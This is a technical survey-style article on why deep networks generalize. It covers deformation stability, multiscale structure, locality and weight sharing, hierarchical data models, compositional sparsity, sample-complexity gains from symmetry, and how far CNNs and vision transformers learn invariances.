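Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat built networks of this kind by hand, called scattering transforms, and conjectured that ordinary networks learn a similar stability in training. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested the conjecture. They generated random smooth deformations by adding sine waves with random heights, held the edges of the picture still, and set the strength so that a typical pixel near the centre moved by about one pixel. For each network they then computed

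R = ‖f(τ·x) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where η is random noise that changes the pixels by as much as the deformation does, and the top and bottom are each medians over many test pictures. A value of 1 means that the network is as sensitive to smooth deformation as to noise.

Before training, R was about 1 even for modern convolutional networks, so their architecture does not provide this stability. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 on four standard image datasets. R began to drop once the training set had roughly a thousand examples, and the drop depended only mildly on data augmentation with shifts, crops and mirror flips. In a fully connected network, whose architecture does not encode the image grid, R rose during training.

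Across 15 architectures trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of R and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97. The error was close to 0.2√R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2 per cent. Stability to deformation without the comparison to noise predicted error much less well. Sensitivity to noise grew with the size of the training set, and sensitivity to deformation sometimes did too. The inequality above limits absolute changes in the output, which is not quite the property that distinguishes good networks. Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier must change its output sharply near the boundary between two classes, and that it does better if those changes do not lie along smooth deformations.

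The correlation does not show that stability causes accuracy. The architectures differ in many other ways, and stability could be a by-product of learning the task well. Pre-training one architecture on the much larger ImageNet dataset improved both its accuracy and its relative stability, which fits either explanation.

### Handling one scale at a time

Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that stability does not overcome the curse of dimensionality, because "too many" functions still satisfy the inequality as the domain grows. Stability limits how much a function's output can differ between a picture and its slightly deformed copies, but it does not relate the outputs for unrelated pictures. Exact invariance has the same limitation.

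They therefore add scale separation. Suppose we merge neighbouring places of the domain Ω again and again to get a series of coarser domains Ω₁, …, Ω_J. A function f is locally stable at scale j if

f ≈ f_j ∘ P_j,

where P_j summarises the signal on the coarser domain Ω_j, and f_j computes the answer from that summary. The summary is usually nonlinear, since a plain average would blur away details that matter. Distant parts of the picture can still affect each other, but only through the summaries.

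Bronstein's Oxford lecture illustrates this with three tasks. A coarse version of the photograph is enough to distinguish a beach from a mountain, so f_j has few inputs. We can distinguish brick from grass by adding up a function of small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. Recognizing handwritten digits is harder because the coarse version loses necessary detail and separate patches do not show the overall shape. For tasks like these, the summary has to be built in several steps.

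The saving is large but not enough on its own. By the earlier count, learning a generic function of a 3 by 3 colour patch, which has 27 inputs, still takes 10^27 examples at an accuracy of 0.1, so the parts must be simpler than generic functions of their inputs. According to the lecture, there is still no complete theory of which functions a multiscale network can learn efficiently.

### Locality or weight sharing?

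A convolutional layer applies filters to small patches of its input (locality) and uses the same filters at every position (weight sharing). Only weight sharing follows from shift symmetry. A locally connected network also uses small patches but learns different filters for each position.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, compared the effects of locality and weight sharing. Their target functions sum a random function g over all patches of t neighbouring inputs. The learners are kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. These kernels correspond to very wide networks with one hidden layer, whose features barely change during training. The networks act on patches of size s, with or without weight sharing.

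If the learner's patches are at least as large as the target's, the test error falls with the number of examples P as

error ∼ P^(−β), with β = α/s,

where α measures the smoothness of the target. The scaling exponent β does not depend on the total number of inputs d, and it is the same with and without weight sharing. Weight sharing only divides the number of examples needed by the number of patch positions, because a learner without it has to learn the same function separately at each position.

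With α = 1 and patches of three inputs, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples. If one patch covers all nine inputs, it takes 512 times as many, so the curse of dimensionality returns. If the learner's patches are smaller than the target's, more data does not help.

The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its predictions matched simulations from a few hundred examples onwards. On CIFAR-10, error also fell faster for local kernels with smaller patches. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) restates the result and again attributes it to locality. However, the target is a plain sum over patches, so it has no parts made of smaller parts, and the learners cannot discover new features.

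### Learning a hierarchy

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that do have parts within parts. Their Random Hierarchy Model is an artificial grammar. Each class can produce any of m strings of s symbols, each of those symbols can produce any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The strings that one symbol can produce are synonyms, and no two symbols share a string. The network receives only the d = s^L symbols at the bottom level and must name the class.

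With n_c classes, a deep network needs about

P* = n_c · m^L

examples. This grows only as a power of d, because d itself grows exponentially with L. For eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol, strings of two and three levels, P* is 4096, while up to 16.8 million different inputs are possible. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

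The formula follows from how a network can detect synonyms. Within each class, two synonyms are equally likely to appear at a given position, while strings with different meanings usually are not. If each level has v symbols, the relative size of these differences is about (mv/m^L)^½, and the random error in estimating them from P examples is about (n_c·mv/P)^½. The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L. With more examples than this, the network can give synonyms the same representation, which reduces the number of levels in the problem.

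Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms in the input. The hidden layers stopped reacting to the swaps and the test error fell at the same number of training examples. The researchers also built a version of the task that kept the hierarchy but removed the simple statistical clues to it, so that no string was more common in one class than in another. Deep convolutional networks then performed close to chance, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs.

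Deep fully connected networks also learned the original task from a similar number of examples, although they have neither locality nor weight sharing built in. Networks whose features barely change during training failed, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. For this task, depth and the ability to learn features mattered more than a built-in geometric prior. For a rough comparison with real data, the researchers assumed that CIFAR-10 has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimated that learning it would take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, about what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, so the agreement is weak evidence.

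The original model has no counterpart to smooth deformation, since changing a single symbol can change the class. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, therefore inserted blanks between the meaningful symbols so that the symbols could move slightly without changing the class. Networks learned the task and became insensitive to both these movements and synonym swaps at the same number of training examples. Stability and accuracy may therefore both result from learning the hierarchy, which would explain the correlation that Petrini and colleagues found between them. Testing this explanation on photographs would require a way to swap visual synonyms, which Tomasini and Wyart did not have.

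The blanks also make weight sharing more valuable. In a hierarchy of depth L with k blanks for each meaningful symbol, a locally connected network needs (k + 1)^L times as many examples, up to a constant factor, while a convolutional network needs only (k + 1)² times as many, regardless of depth.

Weight sharing can even change the scaling exponent. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the same kind of grammar. To learn each further level of the hierarchy, a transformer needed about m² times as much data, but a convolutional network needed only m times as much. In one test, with 16 symbols and m = 4 synonyms for each, the theory predicts that the avoidable part of the loss falls with the number of training examples P as 1/√P for the transformer and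 1/P for the convolutional network, and the measured curves agreed. Locally connected networks matched the convolutional ones at first and then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that weight sharing caused the difference.

Hierarchical feature learning is a plausible explanation for the contrast with the 2021 result. The grammar uses the same rules at every position, so a network with shared weights that learns a rule in one place can apply it everywhere. It can then use the resulting higher-level symbols to detect the next level, where the correlations are stronger. The 2021 kernel methods learn no features and have no hierarchy of levels to work through, so weight sharing improves them by only a constant factor.

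The 2025 comparison favours convolution in other ways, because the filters matched the branches of the grammar exactly and the transformers had only attention layers. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) also reports close agreement between theory and trained transformers on hierarchical languages. Unlike natural language, these grammars have fixed tree shapes and no ambiguity. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned a hierarchical rule when a simpler one also fitted the training data.

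### Small parts without symmetry

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators offer a rival account that doesn't require symmetry. *Position* (2025) calls a function of d variables compositionally sparse if we can build it from parts that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of parts grows at most polynomially with d. We can draw such a function as a graph that runs from the inputs through the parts to the output.

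Suppose a function combines 1024 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one output remains. It has 1023 parts with two inputs each. If approximating a part to accuracy ε takes about ε^(−2) network units, then at ε = 0.1 each part takes about 100 units and the whole function takes about 100,000, ignoring the errors that build up from level to level. A generic function of 1024 inputs would take about 10^1024 units. All 1023 parts may be different, so the function may have no symmetry for weight sharing to exploit.

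*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a saving of this kind for networks whose weights are limited in size. The approximation rate depends on the number of inputs to each part instead of the total number of inputs, and it worsens somewhat as the number of levels increases.

*Position* proves a conjecture by Poggio and Maia Fraser that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. The proof translates the calculation into a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, each with a few inputs. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly converts explicit computations into networks with bounds on their depth, width and size.

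This breadth is also a weakness if the aim is to explain learning. Parity, the task of deciding whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones, is compositionally sparse because we can combine the bits in pairs, but gradient-based training cannot learn it efficiently. It is the simplest case of the hierarchy without correlations on which the deep networks failed. The approximation theorems are about how many units a network needs to represent a function, and training may still never find that function even if the network can represent it. Similarly, Tomasini and Wyart note that a training set of polynomial size contains enough information to reconstruct a hierarchical function, but the search may take an immense amount of time.

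*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects that some real problems are not compositionally sparse, such as predicting the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. This is a fair objection to the informal claim that a few simple parts are enough, but it is less convincing against the formal definition, which allows polynomially many parts. The pull between two bodies depends only on those two, and a simulation adds up such pulls over many small time steps. Bronstein and colleagues use gravity-like forces to illustrate scale separation, because the fast multipole method speeds up these simulations by treating a cluster of bodies as one source.

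The two accounts differ most over where the graph of parts comes from. In a convolutional network, the designer supplies it by assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together. Compositional sparsity guarantees that some graph exists but does not identify it, so training has to find it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) distinguishes whether a compositional solution exists from whether training reaches it, and finds that trained networks reach it only within a narrow range of architectures.

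## How much data does a known symmetry save?

The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed copies. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the orbit of (1, 0, 0, 0) under shifts has four members, one for each position of the bright pixel. An invariant function has the same value on every member of an orbit, so the label of one member is also the label of the other three. A learner with the symmetry built in has to find one value per orbit instead of one per input. If the group has |G| transformations and most orbits have |G| members, each example should be worth |G| examples.

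This argument assumes that a learner without built-in symmetry learns nothing about an example's transformed copies from seeing the example. If ordinary training already generalized to those copies, building in the symmetry would save no data.

### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier bounds on the error of invariant learners could not exclude this possibility, because they covered only the worst case. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, excluded it for linear models. They split a predictor f into f̄, its average over each orbit, and the remainder f⊥ = f − f̄. If the correct function is invariant, and every input is as likely to occur as its transformed copies, the expected squared errors satisfy

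error(f) − error(f̄) = E[ f⊥(x)² ].

The right side is never negative, and it is zero only if f was already invariant. To calculate the size of the gain, Elesedy and Zaidi assume a linear target, label noise with variance σ², and n examples whose d inputs follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. When n > d + 1, fitting by least squares and then averaging lowers the expected error by

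σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent linear functions that average to zero over the group.

With 100 inputs, 200 examples and σ² = 1, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 100/99, or about 1.01, on top of the noise. If the target is invariant under all permutations of the inputs, the only invariant linear functions are multiples of their sum, so dim A = 99 and averaging reduces this error to about 0.01. If the target is invariant only under a reflection that reverses the sign of one input, dim A = 1 and averaging removes only about 0.01. The reduction depends on dim A rather than the size of the group. For a linear model, the 100 cyclic shifts of the inputs reduce the error as much as all the permutations do, because they also leave only multiples of the sum invariant.

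Group size matters more for flexible learners. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, studied kernel methods on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with a target exactly invariant under a group G of permutations of the coordinates. They wrote functions as sums of waves on the sphere and counted how many waves of each frequency are invariant. At high frequencies, the invariant fraction approaches 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of permutations in the group, so an invariant learner has 1/|G| as many coefficients to estimate. With enough data, it does as well with n examples as an ordinary kernel method does with n·|G|.

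The saving is smaller with little data, because a learner can then estimate only low-frequency waves, and a larger fraction of those are invariant. As data grows, the saving approaches its full size quickly for shifts, because they move every coordinate, and slowly for permutations, because many of them move only a few. Swapping two coordinates out of 100 barely changes most smooth functions, so assuming that the swap makes no difference rules out little at first. In simulations with 12 inputs, the saving from shifts within blocks of two inputs appeared later than the saving from shifts within blocks of six.

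Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the result to curved spaces and continuous groups. They again assume a kernel method and a smooth, exactly invariant target, and for simplicity they draw the inputs uniformly from the space M. The error beyond the noise is then proportional to

( σ² · vol(M/G) / n )^(s/(s + d/2)).

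Here s measures the smoothness of the target, M/G is the space with one point for each orbit, vol(M/G) is its volume, and d is its dimension. A finite group divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group can also lower d, so that the error falls faster as n grows. A function on the plane that is invariant under rotations about the origin depends only on the distance from the origin, so a two-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional. A cloud of m points in space has 3m coordinates, and ignoring its position and orientation lowers the dimension to 3m − 6. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method has a better worst case.

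In this theory, a finite group such as the shifts of a pixel grid never changes the scaling exponent. But convolution did change the exponent in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments on hierarchical grammars, where the networks learned features. The kernel theorems may therefore understate how much data a symmetry can save a network that builds later features from earlier ones.

*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learning by trial and error. In its example of a ring with 100,000 states, the symmetry cuts the number of trials by a factor of up to 100,000. This is an extreme case because rotating the ring can move any state to any other, so there is only one state to learn about.

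Showing that a symmetric network is more accurate does not by itself confirm the predicted |G|-fold saving in data. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) points out that Cohen and Welling compared networks at fixed training-set sizes, but did not measure how the amount of data needed changes with the size of the group or test a wrong group with orbits of the same size.

### Pictures, sets and point clouds

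If the edges wrap round, a 32 by 32 grid has 1024 shifts. Using this symmetry reduces the earlier requirement of 10^3072 examples for a colour picture to about 10^3069. Adding quarter turns and mirror flips makes the group eight times larger and reduces the requirement to about 10^3068, which is still infeasible.

If the target is only known to be Lipschitz, the squared error in the analysis by Bietti and colleagues falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+1)), with or without the symmetry. For d = 3072, halving the error takes more than 10^462 times as many examples.

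Permutation groups are far larger. A set of 100 items has 100! orderings, or about 10^158. If each item is a point with three coordinates, the input has 300 numbers, and the input space contains 10^300 cells of width 0.1. Ignoring the order of the points leaves about 10^144 cases. The saving is close to the full size of the group, but learning is still impossible without further assumptions.

If each item is a single number, there are only 10^100 cells, so the saving cannot be as large as 10^158. With only ten intervals between 0 and 1, many of the 100 numbers must share an interval, and swapping two numbers in the same interval leaves the cell unchanged. Under permutation symmetry, only the count in each interval matters, which leaves about 4 × 10^12 cases. The symmetry removes most of the difficulty here, but only because the accuracy is so coarse. At an accuracy of 0.01, about 5 × 10^58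 cases remain.

Tolerance for small deformations can also save more data than exact shift symmetry does. Bietti and colleagues model deformations of a ring as permutations that change the separation between any two places by at most a fixed proportion. A ring of d places has only d shifts, but it has at least about 1.714^d of these deformations, or over 10^23 for 100 places. The saving they prove is smaller than this number but also grows exponentially with d. Their deformations shuffle nearby pixels instead of stretching the picture smoothly, so the model is only a rough guide to photographs. Even with this saving, the curse of dimensionality still applies to targets that are not smooth.

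### The computational cost

A problem may need few examples and still take an enormous amount of computation. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that some fairly simple classes of symmetric functions are exponentially hard to learn in the worst case. The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, much as gradient descent does. They conclude that guaranteeing learning requires assumptions beyond symmetry and simplicity, about either the function or the training. They leave continuous groups as an open question and note that some restricted kinds of network can be learned.

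Enforcing a symmetry also takes computation, and averaging over every transformation is infeasible for a large group. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids this averaging for kernel regression with finite groups. A function that is invariant under a few transformations is also invariant under every combination of them, and at most log₂|G| well-chosen transformations generate a whole finite group. For example, a swap of two neighbours and a cyclic shift of all the items generate every permutation of 100 items. The algorithm finds the best fit that is invariant under the chosen transformations.

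An infinite group may have no finite set of transformations that generates all the others. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws transformations at random. Each useful draw rules out some of the remaining non-invariant functions, and with r features at most r useful draws are needed. The paper also covers the case where the symmetry is an unknown, fairly large part of a known finite group. For each random transformation, the algorithm fits the data with and without requiring invariance under it, and keeps the requirement if it does not noticeably worsen the error on held-out examples.

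These algorithms are consistent with the hardness result because their running time is polynomial in the number of examples, which may itself have to be extremely large. For general smooth functions, the guaranteed error is also no lower than without the symmetry, so the algorithm provides exact invariance without a proven saving in data. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method can provide both the invariance and a proven saving for these functions. The 2026 algorithm provides both when the number of features is fixed and finite.

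Averaging transformed copies of a function takes far fewer copies to reach approximate symmetry than exact symmetry. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) show in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* that, for a sufficiently rich class of functions, exact invariance takes all |G| copies, one for each transformation in the symmetry group G. Cutting the squared departure from invariance to a fraction ε of its original value takes only on the order of log|G|/ε copies, which we can choose at random. In their illustration with 100 rotations of the plane, averaging over five random rotations makes the function nearly symmetric. For permutations of 100 items and ε = 0.1, their bound is about 10,000 copies, compared with 10^158 for exact invariance.

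The comparison applies only to finite groups and to averages that use the same weights for every input. Other ways of enforcing symmetry can require less computation. For example, the two-weight layer for sets is exactly permutation-equivariant without averaging.

However, a layer with built-in symmetry may exclude some functions that have the right symmetry. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, prove this for the attention layers of transformers, which usually run several attention steps, called heads, in parallel and add the results. If a layer with two heads is equivariant under a mirror flip, either each head is equivariant by itself or the flip swaps the two heads. Both designs are correct, but the designer has to choose one before training.

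The number of such choices grows very quickly. With the eight symmetries of a square, eight heads and 768 numbers per token, covering every equivariant function that one unconstrained layer can represent would take at least 10^96 designs. Ông and Bökman also trained six equivariant designs to imitate one another. With two partial exceptions, each learned to imitate only a layer of its own design, while an unconstrained layer learned to imitate all six. A single equivariant layer can cover all the designs if it has |G| times as many heads. It needs no more free weights than the unconstrained layer, but at least |G| times as much computation.

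### Wrong symmetries and preferred orientations

If a 6 turned upside down matches a 9 exactly, a network with built-in invariance under half turns will get one of them wrong however many examples it trains on. An unconstrained network may do worse with few examples but can keep improving with more, so the better choice can depend on the amount of data. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) finds that, in a generic setting with cyclic groups, such as the shifts of a ring, full equivariance is best below a sharp threshold in the number of examples and no built-in symmetry is best above it.

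Handwritten 6s and 9s usually differ a little even after a half turn, so a rotation-invariant function could in principle label them all correctly. But it couldn't use the most obvious clue, that people write digits the right way up. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) calls this distributional symmetry breaking, where the correct answer respects the symmetry but some transformed copies of an input are more likely than others.

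One way to measure how far a dataset departs from rotational symmetry is to rotate a random half of it and train a small network to tell the rotated examples from the originals. If the data have no preferred orientation, the network cannot do better than 50 per cent accuracy on new examples. It can approach 100 per cent if every object comes in one recognisable orientation. When the rotations are random multiples of 90 degrees, the limit is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of them leave the image unchanged.

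Lawrence and colleagues then compared three kinds of training on the original task, always testing on data in their original orientations. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. QM7b contains about 7,000 small molecules, and QM9 about 133,000. For the molecules, the table gives the error in predicting the dipole moment, which describes how electric charge is distributed.

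| Dataset | Detection of rotated examples | Measure on the original task | No symmetry | Augmentation | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.9% | Accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 | 93.9% | Accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM7b | 89.7% | Error (thousandths of an atomic unit) | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9 | 98.3% | Error (thousandths of a debye) | 275 | 245 | 131 |

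All four datasets have strongly preferred orientations. In QM9, the software that generated the molecular shapes probably caused this, since it has options for aligning them. But imposing symmetry lowered accuracy only on the MNIST digits and the ModelNet40 objects, and it helped with the molecules even when they were tested in their usual orientations. The accuracy of the unconstrained networks also depends on those orientations. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects, the accuracy of networks trained without augmentation fell from 78.1 to 16.9 per cent on ModelNet40 and from 98.8 to 40.7 per cent on MNIST.

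Their analysis of linear regression shows how augmentation with a correct symmetry can hurt. Suppose a non-invariant feature closely tracks an invariant one that determines the label. The non-invariant feature is then a useful substitute, but augmentation makes it useless. This can raise the error when there are more features than examples. When there are more examples than features, full augmentation always helps in their model because it leaves fewer weights to estimate. Averaging an already fitted predictor over the symmetry's transformations is riskier. Elesedy and Zaidi proved that this cannot increase the error if the data have no preferred orientation, but without that assumption it can make the error arbitrarily large.

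To test whether orientation helped predict the labels in the real datasets, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict them from orientation alone. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation. For three properties of the QM9 molecules, the original orientations reduced the error by only about 2 to 5 per cent. They also made an artificial version of QM7b by rotating every molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis. On this version, an unconstrained network beat the equivariant one, which could not use the alignment.

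This explains why symmetry did little harm on the molecules, but not why it helped. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the small parts of an object occur in many orientations even when the whole object does not. When they cut the QM9 molecules into neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the detection rate fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. On ModelNet40, the rate in this test was 96.6 per cent for whole objects of 1024 points, but 55.6 per cent for groups of ten neighbouring points. An equivariant network that works on small neighbourhoods can therefore reuse what it learns about a chemical group wherever it occurs and whichever way it faces. This remains a hypothesis, since Lawrence and colleagues measured the orientations of the parts but did not show that they cause the gain.

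## Do networks learn symmetries that nobody built in?

If an ordinary network can learn a symmetry from its training data, there is less reason to build that symmetry in. Whether networks can do this for images became a pressing question in 2020, when a network without the usual convolutional design matched the performance of convolutional ones.

### The vision transformer and the one-pixel shift

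Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. This vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, but its design does not make the answer independent of where an object is. After pre-training on very large image collections, it still matched the best convolutional networks on smaller benchmarks, with much less computation for training.

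Convolutional networks are less invariant to small shifts than their design suggests. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by a single pixel. People cannot see the difference, but the network's predicted label changed for up to 30 per cent of the photographs.

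The main cause is subsampling, which can limit equivariance to shifts by an even number of pixels. For example, if a detector responds only at the exact pixel where it finds the tip of an ear, subsampling keeps the response only when that pixel is even-numbered. Repeated subsampling makes this worse. In InceptionResNetV2, the last layer keeps about one position in 60 along each axis, so exact invariance holds for only about one shift in 3600.

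Blurring before subsampling spreads the response over neighbouring pixels, but a later nonlinear step can undo the benefit. In an example by Azulay and Weiss, a blurred spike becomes (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0) after subsampling, depending on its original position. Both lists add up to 8, but if the next step discards everything below 5, the sums become 0 and 6. In networks with blurring added, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 per cent of the time when the photographs were an unfamiliar size.

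These networks had also trained on randomly shifted crops, but Azulay and Weiss found that they had learned to ignore shifts only for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre a dog's face and fill the frame with it, and for test photographs of this kind a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's label. For the least typical photographs, the chance of a change approached 30 per cent. A convolutional network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of a size it had never trained on, and was about as accurate as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. However, leaving out subsampling requires too much computation for large pictures. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic changes of this kind.

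### Measuring learned symmetry

To compare networks with different designs, we need a measure of how nearly a trained network obeys a symmetry. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use

𝓛f(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t · x) ] at t = 0,

where g_t moves the picture by a distance t and g_t⁻¹ reverses the matching movement of the output. A classifier's output should not move at all, so for a classifier g_t⁻¹ does nothing, and the formula gives the rate at which the output changes when the picture starts to move. Squaring this rate, averaging over pictures and dividing by the number of outputs gives the local equivariance error, which is zero for an exactly equivariant network.

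Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate networks had lower equivariance errors under shifts, rotations and shears. Among networks of equal accuracy, convolutional designs were no more equivariant than vision transformers. Adding a blur step to a convolutional network lowered the error, but larger models, more data or better training lowered it further, even when the training method had no obvious connection to symmetry. The measure concerns very small movements, but the trends were similar in tests with shifts of up to ten pixels.

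The chain rule lets researchers divide the error among a network's layers. Much of the error comes from aliasing, in which a ripple too fine for the pixel grid looks like a coarser one. A row of 32 pixels can show at most 16 cycles, so a ripple of 20 cycles looks like a ripple of 12. When the picture moves to the right, this false ripple moves to the left. Subsampling causes aliasing by making the grid coarser. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU cause it by putting sharp corners into smooth waves, which adds ripples too fine for the grid. Vision transformers share most of these steps with convolutional networks, and cutting a picture into patches is a severe form of subsampling. This helps explain why convolution gives so little advantage on the measure.

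Learned symmetry weakens on unfamiliar data. The networks, whatever their architecture, were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and less still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that a built-in symmetry, by contrast, remains exact for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Architecture or data?

The 410 networks differed in many ways at once. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) compared only two networks, the convolutional network ResNet18 and a vision transformer, before and after training on ImageNet. It scored invariance as 1 − d/b, where d is the distance between a network's representations of a picture and its transformed copy, and b is the distance between its representations of two unrelated pictures. A score of 1 means full invariance.

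Training made both the ResNet18 and the vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes of colour and lighting. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts, even before training. The untrained ResNet18 was equivariant to shifts, as its design implies, but not invariant to them. Standard augmentation raised invariance to shifts only a little further, so Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training images themselves.

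Training also made the networks less invariant to rotation and shear. By a separate measure, these transformations explained little of the variation among ImageNet pictures of the same class. An ordinary network therefore learns the symmetries that help with its data, which may not be the ones a designer would choose.

Augmentation still improved accuracy. ResNet18 classified 63.5 per cent of test photographs correctly without it and 69.1 per cent when trained on randomly shifted copies, even though convolution is supposed to handle shifts already. Adding changes of size in the standard way raised accuracy only to 70.1 per cent.

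### Which symmetries does a transformer learn most easily?

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) used three-dimensional point clouds because photographs make it hard to study one symmetry at a time. Their transformer had two blocks, one attention head per block and about 51,000 weights. Each token held the three coordinates of one point. The network had no position encodings or mask, so it was permutation-equivariant by design, but it had no built-in symmetry under movements in space.

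For each symmetry group, the researchers trained the network on a limited number of randomly transformed copies of each object. They then measured its accuracy on transformed test objects and how much its predicted probabilities differed between an object and its copies. One dataset has five classes of artificial shape: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. Stretching or shearing a shape does not change its class, so the correct answer is invariant under every group in the study. The other, ModelNet10, has ten categories of everyday objects.

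The groups fell into an order according to how many copies the network needed and how well it did with them:

1. Single angle-preserving groups were easiest. These are shifts, uniform scaling, and rotations with or without reflections. On ModelNet10, shifts and scaling needed few copies and rotations needed more.
2. Compositions of these were harder, such as rotations combined with shifts, or with shifts and scaling.
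3. Groups that include shears and other maps that change angles were hardest. Even with many copies, accuracy stayed lower and the predictions less stable.

On the artificial shapes, the network learned the first two kinds about equally well, and the gap between them appeared only on ModelNet10.

Part of this order may come from the size of the groups. A shift takes three numbers to specify, a rotation three and a uniform scaling one, so a combination of all three takes seven. A fixed number of random copies covers a seven-dimensional group much more thinly than a group of one or three dimensions. Santos-Escriche and colleagues give this as one reason why compositions are harder. The same reasoning applies to the groups with shears, which take eight to twelve numbers. Size probably does not explain everything, since on the artificial shapes the network handled the seven-dimensional group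 well and the eight-dimensional one badly.

A harder test used transformations larger than any in training. The networks trained on rotations of less than 90 degrees, shifts of less than 1.5 units and enlargements of less than 1.5 times, and were then tested on rotations between 90 and 180 degrees, shifts between 1.5 and 3 units and enlargements between 1.5 and 2 times. The larger shifts are substantial because the objects fit in a box two units wide.

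The comparison included two other networks of about the same size, DeepSets and PointNet. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also processes points separately, but its extra modules predict a matrix from the whole cloud and apply it to every point, which can turn an object to a standard pose. All three networks handled the larger enlargements. DeepSets did worst on the other groups, and its accuracy under the larger shifts was close to chance. PointNet was the most accurate under rotation, with the transformer close behind. Under the larger shifts, the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet and its predictions were much more stable.

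The three networks were trained on the same objects with the same kinds of copies, so the training data cannot explain these differences. Unlike DeepSets, a transformer compares points with one another before adding up the results.

### How the transformer does it

For rotation, the relevant step is computing the attention score between two points. The score is proportional to x_iᵀBx_j, where x_i and x_j are the points' vectors and B combines the learned query and key matrices. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the ordinary inner product, which depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and their inner product is still 1. If B instead used only the first coordinates, the same turn would change x_iᵀBx_j from 1 to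 0.

Attention weights can stay the same under rotation even if B is not exactly a multiple of the identity. Adding the same number to all of a point's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so only the differences between those scores must stay the same. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove this condition and show that the attention weights of trained networks hardly change when a test object rotates. Stable weights are not enough to make the final answer invariant, because the values they average still rotate with the object.

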